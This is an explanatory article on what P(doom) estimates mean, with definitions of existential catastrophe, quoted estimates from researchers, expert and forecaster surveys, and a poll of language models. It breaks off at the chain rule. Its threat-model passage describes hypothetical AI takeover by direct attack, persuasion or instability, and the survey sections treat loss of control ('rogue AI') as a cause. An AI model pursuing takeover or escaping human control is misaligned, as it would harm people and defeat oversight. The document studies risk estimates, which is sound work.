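# Probability of doom: what a P(doom) figure means and how assumptions about violence and instability change it

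## What does a P(doom) figure measure?

P(doom) is a person's or group's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(X) means the probability of X. "Doom" has no agreed definition, which causes much of the confusion about the figures. Newspapers have written about the term since 2023, and a dispute over one such figure brought it to millions of people's attention in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and said, "I personally think it is >10% within the next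 decade." CBS News reported his statement on 9 September in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Newspapers misreported Hubinger's sentence even though it is short and fairly precise. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives the estimate correctly in the body of the article, but a box of key facts above it attributes his personal figure to Anthropic. The company has assigned no such probability, as Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* pointed out. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

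The earliest known use of "P(doom)" appears to be a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI risk. The term remained insider shorthand until 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, began to warn the public about the technology's possible dangers. Interviewers began asking people in the industry for their P(doom). Recorded answers now range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta) to above 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

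### A degree of belief

A P(doom) figure has to be a subjective probability, a degree of belief expressed as a number. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there is no record of past civilisations that built advanced AI. Someone who says 10% thinks the catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. A forecaster who gives many events a 10% chance can later check whether about one in ten happened. Extinction can't be checked this way because it can happen only once and would leave nobody to record the result.

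Published P(doom) figures are credences, meaning the probabilities that people actually assign. Philosophers distinguish credence from two other kinds of probability that are easily mistaken for it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) separates it from evidential probability, which is how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, whatever anyone believes. The other kind is objective chance, which is a feature of the world and may be high even if nobody knows it. Greaves gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war between one in three and even. Under a theory of how governments behave, some such chance might count as a fact about October 1962, separate from what Kennedy believed. Arguments about P(doom) figures are mostly about evidential probability, or what someone with the available evidence ought to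 believe.

The same person can report two different credences. At a question-and-answer session in June 2024 with METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, Hinton said his independent impression, based on his own reading of the problem, was above 50%. His all-things-considered figure, which allows for what other people think, was 10 to 20%. News reports usually give only the lower figure. The two figures measure different things, which matters when averaging expert opinions. An average of independent impressions counts each person's judgement once, but experts who allow for each other's views have already moved their figures closer together, so agreement among those figures is weaker evidence than it looks.

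Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes Hinton telling CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess." Inside AI labs, according to Axios, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear it as they would hear 10% from an aircraft engineer, who bases the number on test data and a fleet's history. The percentage alone does not show whether the speaker has that kind of evidence.

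### Outcome, time limit, conditions and causes

Two P(doom) figures can be compared only if each specifies the outcome, the deadline, any conditions, and the causes it covers. Hubinger's estimate specifies these better than most. It covers the death of all humans by about September 2036. He attached no condition, so the figure accounts for the chance that nobody builds a dangerous system in time and the chance that people prevent the worst. His follow-up post, quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, narrows the cause. He rates the risk from current models as low and is worried about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work) arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. The post leaves open whether a human group killing everyone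 with an AI-designed pathogen would count. His colleague Samuel Marks described the same fear with a wider outcome, "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and a vaguer deadline, "the next few years".

A P(doom) figure depends on the period it covers. The probability can only stay level or rise as the period lengthens, so one person can consistently hold a low figure for 2030, a higher one for 2100 and a higher one still for the indefinite future. The podcaster Lex Fridman reportedly means the indefinite future when he asks guests for their P(doom), while many researchers have the next ten years in mind. Coxon said that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which describes a possibility and gives no percentage. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that he also told CNN there is no risk of extinction "right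 now", because current models are not capable enough. The two statements are consistent because they concern different years.

Conditions can move a figure further than anything else. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, gave 50% in October 2026, on the condition that someone creates artificial superintelligence. That is a conditional probability, and turning it into an unconditional one takes a second judgement, about whether and when superintelligence arrives:

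$$P(\text{doom}) = P(\text{doom} \mid S)\,P(S) + P(\text{doom} \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)$$

where S is the event that someone builds it within the period. A person who shared Irving's 50% and gave S a 40% chance this century would get 20% from the first term. Quoted side by side without their conditions, the 50% and the 20% would look like a disagreement.

The other common condition is how people respond to the danger. Coxon told the BBC that there is "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future" if progress does not slow down. Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* quotes the statement in full. Without that condition, the statement would give the same chance of doom whatever people do. Some critics dislike P(doom) because an unconditional figure looks fixed, when it depends on future laws and research.

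P(doom) figures also differ in which causes of doom they count. Many writers reserve the term for misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Others also count harm that people might do to each other with AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a figure of 10 to 25% in a 2023 interview, which combines failures of the systems themselves with harm that people, organisations and states might do with them. In September 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. The review essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and maybe 8% for people causing extinction or permanent disempowerment with AI in other ways, but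 uses P(doom) only for the first. Someone with the same beliefs who counted both would give a figure about four times as high.

Bengio's estimate mixes the causes too, and he explained in unusual detail how he reached it. "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic," he said in July 2023. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level abilities within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI, or humans using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so he must have lowered the figure to 20% for some other reason, presumably to allow for attacks that fail.

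### Five outcomes

Five terms cover most of what people mean by "doom".

| Outcome | What has to happen | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | All humans die, or so many that the species does not recover | Inside existential catastrophe; also a mass-death catastrophe if the deaths come within a few years |
| Mass-death catastrophe | An event kills more than 10% of the world's population within a few years | Overlaps with the others; humanity may recover fully |
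| AI takeover | AI systems that do not share human aims hold decisive power over the world, whether or not people die | Inside permanent disempowerment, if it lasts |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humans lose control over humanity's future for good, by takeover or by gradual loss of influence | Inside existential catastrophe, on most readings |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or any other permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term prospects | The widest of the permanent outcomes |

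Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so nobody can coherently give it a higher probability than existential catastrophe for the same period and causes. No such rule holds between existential catastrophe and mass death, because either can happen without the other. A war that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be a mass-death catastrophe but not an existential one, while a permanent takeover could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

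The last row of the table, existential catastrophe, is the hardest to define. Greaves starts with the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, and finds two problems with it. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only at the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can count. The end of Homo sapiens also need not be a loss if successors with comparable intelligence and capacity for feeling carry on. She allows that AI could replace humanity without an existential catastrophe, provided the future still held large numbers of beings with good lives. Most people who quote a P(doom) would surely still call the death of every human doom.

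Extinction also leaves out futures that seem about as bad. Among her cases are a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors never regain an advanced civilisation, and a world dictatorship that technology makes permanent. Nick Bostrom's definition of 2013, probably the most cited, therefore adds the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential for desirable development. Toby Ord's, from 2020, is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves thinks "potential" hides a difficulty. If it means the best future that remains possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling has destroyed no potential, since the good future is still possible. She would rather work with expected value, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. An event C then qualifies when

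$$E[V,p] - E[V,p_C] > \alpha\,\bigl(E[V,p] - E[V,p_X]\bigr)$$

Here V is the value of the future, p is the probabilities that the evidence supported before the event, and p_C is those probabilities adjusted to reflect what C would bring about. X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is some large fraction. The loss of value from C must exceed a fraction α of the loss from extinction. Her preferred definition adds that the loss must be permanent.

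She suggests 90% for α but says that 50% would also be reasonable. An AI takeover that wiped out 70% of the future's expected value would count as an existential catastrophe at 50% but not at 90%, so two people could agree on every forecast about what AI will do and still report different values of P(doom). The definition also measures other disasters against premature extinction. On some views in population ethics, which asks how to value lives that might or might not come into being, premature extinction is no enormous loss, and the definition would need a different benchmark.

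### One person, several figures

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and joined the company's board in September 2026. In April 2023, after listeners misread numbers he had given on a podcast, he published a list of separate estimates. The list shows that a single P(doom) figure is a poor summary of what someone thinks.

He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. That included 15 percentage points for takeover by systems that humans build, and 7 for the case in which those systems stay under control but build smarter ones that eventually take over. He described takeover as humanity losing control over its destiny, which he considered pretty bad in expectation, but he did not equate it with death or even with a terrible future.

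He gave a 20% probability that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI, by which he meant AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 percentage points, and the other 9 came from other causes in a period of very rapid change, such as more destructive war or terrorism. "Most" meant more than half, so even this is not a probability of extinction. He put the probability of takeover at 22%, which implies that if a takeover happened, there was about a 50% chance that most people would still be alive ten years after powerful AI arrived.

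His largest number was 46%, for humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. It is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other things that might go permanently wrong in a period of accelerated change, such as a lasting dystopia, unwise and irreversible commitments, or a civilisation that drives itself mad. Published lists of P(doom) figures tend to give his figure as 50%. A reader would probably take that as the chance that AI kills everyone, but more than half of his 46% comes from futures in which most people survive the decade.

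The estimates changed again under different conditions. In the discussion that followed, another participant gave a 95% or higher chance of disaster if attempts at governance proved ineffective. Christiano replied that he would put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it, compared with 15% when he allowed for realistic efforts. He added that "no effort" is hard to make sense of, since companies want working products and would do some of the safety work anyway. He also told readers to treat all his percentages as having half a significant figure, because he might say 50% one day and 66% or 33% the next. Many of the disagreements that people read into published figures are no larger than that variation.

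In September 2026, he again distinguished between losing control of AI and the deaths that could follow. In a statement that Axios quotes, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and "if that happens then most people could die."

### Sliding between the outcomes

Because "doom" can mean any of these things, a speaker can defend a modest claim and leave listeners with a stronger one. Some writers on AI risk accuse the optimists of doing this. They argue that a low probability of extinction is fairly easy to defend, since keeping humans alive would require very few of a superintelligence's resources. A low probability of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense is much harder to defend, because that category includes every future in which AI systems take nearly all of the reachable universe and leave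 humanity a small, comfortable share. On this argument, a P(doom) of 20%, where doom means extinction, is compatible with a 90% or even 98% chance of existential catastrophe. When Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, put existential risk at 0 to 10% in July 2025, critics wondered whether he meant Bostrom's category or only extinction. The opposite misunderstanding occurs when someone announces a very high P(doom) that consists largely of survivable disempowerment and the audience takes it as a forecast of mass death.

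Many people find Bostrom's category perverse. They take an "existential" threat to mean a threat to existence, so it seems absurd to them to group the loss of distant galaxies that nobody owns with the violent death of everyone alive. A more technical objection is that Bostrom's definition protects Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include AI systems, so whether their expansion counts as a catastrophe depends on what they do with the universe. Both objections have some force as complaints about the word, but they don't rebut the charge of ambiguity and, if anything, illustrate it.

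Two people can give very different P(doom) figures and still nearly agree on the chance of extinction by a given date. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said in August 2025 that his P(doom) was about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 at least 9%. A commenter who thought these figures were too close together gave 60% and 10%. The commenter's P(doom) is five times Buterin's, but their estimates of extinction by 2050 barely differ. They disagree about what happens after 2050 and about how much of doom is something other than death. The critics of sliding propose an easy remedy, which is to give a figure for permanent disempowerment alongside the one for extinction. This would remove most of the room for misunderstanding.

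In January 2024, Isaac King argued for dropping the term. He complained that people who use P(doom) without saying which event they mean talk past each other, since the probability of each event depends on different evidence. He also thought it a hopeless way to persuade anyone, because most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea of AI killing everybody odd, and tend to reject the two together. He added that people had come to announce a high number to show which group they belonged to, while their opponents used it to pick out "doomers" for ridicule. King advised describing the specific event to people at ease with probability and using plain words such as "risky" with everyone else.

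His first complaint seems plainly right. The case for still using numbers of some kind is that "risky" can describe both a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance. People making earlier arguments about the far future had asked others to care about tiny probabilities because the stakes were vast, and many listeners dismissed this as a kind of mathematical blackmail. According to one reply to King, concern about AI spread when those raising it began to claim that the probability was not tiny. That claim is hard to make without something like a figure. People also dispute whether such figures are reliable enough to guide policy.

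### Three ways it could happen

A threat model describes who or what causes the catastrophe, and how. In a direct attack, AI systems use force against people, with weapons or by disabling what people need to live. The feared scenarios listed by the Los Angeles Times include two examples, disrupted water supplies and seized missile-launch systems. On the persuasion route, AI systems gain power without force, through influence or bargaining or because people give it to them. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit called Evitable, told the same newspaper that "we are handing over more and more power" as AI automates the economy. On the instability route, AI leads to war, coups or the breakdown of institutions, which either cause the catastrophe or remove obstacles to it. This route accounts for much of the 9% probability Christiano gives to mass death without a takeover. It also worries some AI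 workers, who, according to Coxon in Business Today, are thinking of buying land in case rapid progress destabilises society. The routes can combine. For example, a government at war might hand its defences to an AI system that later turns them on the population. The number of people who would die along the way differs greatly between routes, so two people with the same P(doom) and different threat models may expect very different futures.

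## What do surveys and forecasting panels find?

AI researchers who answer surveys typically put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 5 or 10%. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within months or a few years, put the chance of extinction from AI well below 1%. People who work on AI safety tend to answer about 25%. These groups answered different questions about different periods, so differences in their beliefs about AI explain only part of the spread.

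The longest-running source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 editions. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports answers from December 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine forecasts, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth wave of questions. The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in the field, and its organisers polled their guests in February 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports what 272 experts think about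 much smaller disasters. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 language models.

| Study | Who answered | Outcome asked about | Time limit | Median | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023, basic wording | 1,321 AI researchers | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% | Middle 90% of answers: 0 to 70% |
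| AI Impacts, October 2023, loss-of-control wording | 661 AI researchers | Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | None | 10% | 19.4% | – |
| AI Impacts, October 2023, 100-year wording | 655 AI researchers | AI advances cause the same outcome | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | – |
| AI Impacts, December 2024, basic wording | AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | AI advances cause the same outcome | None | 10% | 18.3% | Over three wordings, 26% of researchers gave 25% or more |
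| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists, among 80 experts | AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 2100 | 3% | – | Middle 90%, experts and superforecasters together: about one in a million to 37% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | – | As above |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists; superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12%; 2.1% | – | – |
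| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow; 10% if rapid | – | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9, May–June 2026 | AI experts | Catastrophe from any source kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 15% if AI progress is rapid | – | – |
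| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% | 34.1% | Middle half: 14 to 50%; range: 5 to 95% |
| Kauk, November 2026 | 241 language models | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10.0% | 10.2% | Middle 90%: 3.5 to 15.8% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Each of 24 risks has a catastrophic outcome, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 | – | – | 18 of the 24 risks above 10% |

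### How the wording moves researchers' answers

For the 2023 edition, Grace's team invited people who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 of them responded between 5 and 24 October. The team often gave random groups different versions of a question to see how much the phrasing affected the answers. In the basic version of the extinction question, researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second version replaced AI advances with human inability to control advanced AI systems. The third added a 100-year limit to the basic wording.

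The loss-of-control version can't logically have a higher probability than the basic one. If people can't control an AI system and it kills them, AI advances caused their deaths, and the basic version also covers people who use an obedient system to kill everyone. Yet the median answer was 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the basic one. The smaller 2022 edition had shown the same reversal. Each researcher saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves individually. Psychologists have repeatedly found that describing a path to an event makes the event easier to picture, and that people then judge it more probable. So a factor of two between two surveys may come from a single phrase.

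The 100-year limit changed the estimates surprisingly little, leaving the median at 5% and lowering the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%. Researchers may think nearly all the danger falls within that period, or they may have hardly taken the limit into account.

The surveyed researchers' answers about dates suggest that many had no settled estimate before being asked. In 2023, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The 50% date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. They also found that people who named a year for a given probability expected machines to master all tasks in 17 years, while the answers of people who named a probability for a given year implied 34 years. Since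 the format of a question can double these researchers' forecasts about technology they build, there is little reason to expect their estimates of human extinction to be more stable.

For the fourth edition, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to a new sample of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. It received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the basic question was 10%, double the previous figure, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

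The doubling probably overstates how much researchers' views changed. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median stays at 5% until about half the respondents give 10% or more, and then it jumps to 10%. In 2023, between 38 and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the version of the question. Portfolio reports that 51% did so in the fourth edition, across the three versions combined. A shift of a few percentage points in that share could have moved the median from 5 to 10%.

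### Medians and means

In almost every survey of this kind, the mean is well above the median. Most people answer near zero, the lowest possible probability, but a minority answer 50% or more and pull the mean up. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.8%, close to the real result for 2023. The two highest answers account for more than two-thirds of the mean.

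Whether the median or the mean is more useful depends on what the reader wants to know. The median is the middle answer, so a few people who misread the question or type 99% as a protest have little effect on it. But it doesn't reflect how worried the more worried half is. If everyone who answered 50% had said 95% instead, the median would be the same. The mean would rise. It equals the overall probability for someone who picks a respondent at random and adopts that person's estimate, which is a reasonable policy for a reader who has no idea whom to trust. However, a handful of extreme answers can dominate the mean.

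News coverage of the 2023 survey reported the median answer in simplified form. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of early January 2024 as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so the figure for extinction alone should be lower. The headlines also suggest that researchers share a view, but the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0 to 70%. A more alarming headline could have used the mean of the same answers, which was 16%.

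### Who answers

Only about a tenth of those AI Impacts invited to its fourth survey responded. Critics of the series have long suspected that researchers who find talk of extinction silly ignore the invitation, which would inflate the results. For example, if researchers who would give 10% or more were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the 51% of respondents who gave such an answer would correspond to about 26% of those invited.

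That would be a large correction, though it would still leave a quarter of the field giving catastrophe at least a one-in-ten chance. A threefold difference also seems too big, since AI Impacts presents the survey as one about progress in AI, which gives recipients little reason to decide whether to respond based on their views on doom. Grace and colleagues looked for participation bias in 2023 and found that most of the groups of researchers they could compare had responded at similar rates, but nobody can check the opinions of people who never answered. The sample also probably includes too few staff from leading AI companies, and this bias may be growing because those companies publish less than they used to at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

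Researchers who give a high probability of doom may rarely think about the subject. In the fourth edition, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said it of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in reply to an open question. This is apparently the survey that O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. The 3% result is compatible with high probability estimates because the two measure different things. Someone can think that extinction has a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

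The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked the attendees they had selected, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nobody answered below 5%, and nine people answered 70% or more. People generally take up work on existential risk because they think the risk is high, so a high median among them is almost inevitable. One critic objected that the organisers had picked guests partly for their agreement with a particular cluster of ideas, recommended memos by its most central figures and then polled them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos, but accepted that the event drew on a particular part of the field.

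The 25% is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, because the question doesn't mention AI and respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One respondent said that most of their probability came from nuclear war after civilisation collapses, a danger they attributed to technological change in general. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said would not necessarily make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind remained.

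Self-selection can be even stronger in event audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of people at a Harvard University event, who answered a question adapted from the 2023 researcher survey before the event began. Their mean was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean of 16.2%, and their median fell in the 40–60% band. People who choose to attend an event about AI extinction are probably more worried than average. But the poll also offered bands instead of a blank box, added a parenthesis about AI development continuing "unimpeded", and took place after more than two further years of AI progress. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the audience.

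### Specialists against forecasters

AI researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues concede that these researchers are not experts in forecasting and may lack expertise in the non-technical forces that will shape AI. The 2022 tournament's organisers recruited 89 superforecasters, who are experts in forecasting, and 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. They asked both groups how likely a mass-death catastrophe and human extinction were by 2100.

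The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. The groups were closer on the risk from all causes together. Experts as a whole gave 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. AI therefore accounted for much of the disagreement. Both AI specialists and superforecasters thought most AI catastrophes would leave survivors, since each group's figure for extinction was no more than about a quarter of its figure for catastrophe. This comparison is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

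The participants then had four months to change one another's minds. They forecast alone, then in teams of only specialists or only forecasters, and finally in mixed teams, and the organisers rewarded them for sharing their best arguments. The gap between the two groups barely closed. If the specialists had known facts that the forecasters lacked, or the forecasters had found an obvious error in the specialists' reasoning, four months would probably have been enough to show it. The disagreement probably rests on something harder to share, such as different starting assumptions about how the world changes. A good record on short-range questions doesn't settle who is right, and both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

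Individual estimates in the tournament differed by more than the two medians did. The middle 90% of estimates for extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. The top of that range would make AI one of the most likely causes of death for a child alive today. Because the estimates vary so much, a single average represents almost none of the participants' views.

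### Conditional forecasts from LEAP

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked its LEAP panel for the probability that more than 10% of humanity would die within five years, this time conditional on different scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

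| Expert median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI-related catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher in the rapid-progress scenario. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but the risk by 2030 is about twelve times higher. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

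To get an overall probability from these figures, a reader needs to know how likely each scenario is. *Introducing LEAP*, which describes earlier results from the panel, says the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle case is m, the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 comes to

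$$0.23 \times 10\% + 0.49 \times m + 0.28 \times 2\%$$

If m is between 2 and 10%, the total is between about 4 and 8%. This is only a rough guide because it mixes averages from one wave with medians from another. One reader of the earlier report also argued that the institute had misreported what panellists said about the scenarios. The sum still shows that neither the 2% nor the 10% is the panel's P(doom). The total also leaves out takeovers without mass death, which the AI Impacts question would count.

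The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any source by 2100. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put it at 15%, compared with 10% for an AI-related catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert and then took the median, to avoid comparing different people's answers. The median share was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Some experts who gave high shares said that AI is becoming so involved in every path to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. By that reasoning, a nuclear war in the 2050s would probably count as AI-related because AI would have played some part in it. Other panellists thought the main dangers outside AI were substantial in themselves.

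LEAP also asked about political breakdown. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the other eight would also be classed as authoritarian by 2040.

### Smaller disasters

Superforecasters seem to expect serious harm from AI, but their low figures for extinction suggest they doubt that such harm would end humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

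The 2025 study of 272 experts used a similarly low bar for a catastrophic outcome, giving as examples more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts rated 24 risks over three rounds using the Delphi method, which let them revise their answers after seeing the group's. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Assuming practical countermeasures, they still gave more than 10% to five: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; environmental harm; inequality and unemployment; and the centralisation of power.

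The Delphi experts who gave "more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years" were answering a different question from P(doom). Their threshold for deaths is 1 million, whereas a tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people. The financial threshold of $100 billion is lower still, since a bad cyberattack or a few years of rising unemployment could cost that much without killing anyone.

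Even so, the Delphi experts look more pessimistic than the LEAP panel. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. That implies about a 16% chance by 2031. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. The Delphi risks overlap heavily, so the real combined figure must be lower, but only a great deal of overlap would bring it down to 16%. The categories may explain part of the difference, because the Delphi risks include inequality and environmental harm, which build up over years, while LEAP asked about a single event.

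### Asking the language models

On 6 November 2026, Kauk put the basic 2023 question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability, a 90% interval, a short explanation and the most likely cause. He repeated every query five times. At default settings, the models' answers had a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%. Their standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the researchers who answered the question in 2023.

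Kauk made the models choose one of four causes. They chose "rogue AI", the loss of control over AI systems, in 88% of answers. Another 10% went to an AI race, in which competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them. Failures inside organisations got 1%, and malicious use almost nothing. The forced choice hides links between the causes, since a race could lead someone to build a system nobody can control. Kauk's description of the race also included automated warfare in which accidents spiral out of control, so this category contains part of the instability route. However, the models could not choose an answer in which war leads to a loss of control over AI.

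Counting these answers as 241 more expert opinions would be a mistake, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which may well include the survey question and its published results. Developers then trained them further in how to answer sensitive questions. The models referred to surveys, polls, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and may have drawn on such sources in others without mentioning them. Kauk concludes that the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

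A standard formula shows how quickly shared sources reduce the value of extra answers. If n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, it is about ten. Nobody knows the true value for language models, but common training data should push it up. The same arithmetic applies to human experts who read the same papers and one another's forecasts, though their answers are at least spread widely enough to show that they haven't all copied the same number.

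Two of the patterns Kauk found are harder to explain as simple averaging. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, produced higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimate, but the maximum setting raised the upper end of the interval by 2.7 percentage points. He considers the possibility that more capable models' estimates partly reflect better information about their own abilities. His data can't separate this from the more ordinary explanation that newer models share more of their training material, including earlier estimates of the risk. One way to test this would be to train a model without the published estimates and see whether it still produces 10%.

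## How is a P(doom) figure built from smaller judgements?

A survey answer seldom shows how the respondent arrived at it. Some people have published their reasoning, splitting the catastrophe into steps, putting a probability on each step and multiplying. Readers can then see which step two people disagree about. But the result depends partly on how each person divides the catastrophe into steps.

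### The chain rule

If a catastrophe requires n steps, the probability that all of them happen is

$$P(A_1, \dots, A_n) = P(A_1)\times P(A_2 \mid A_1)\times \dots \times P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

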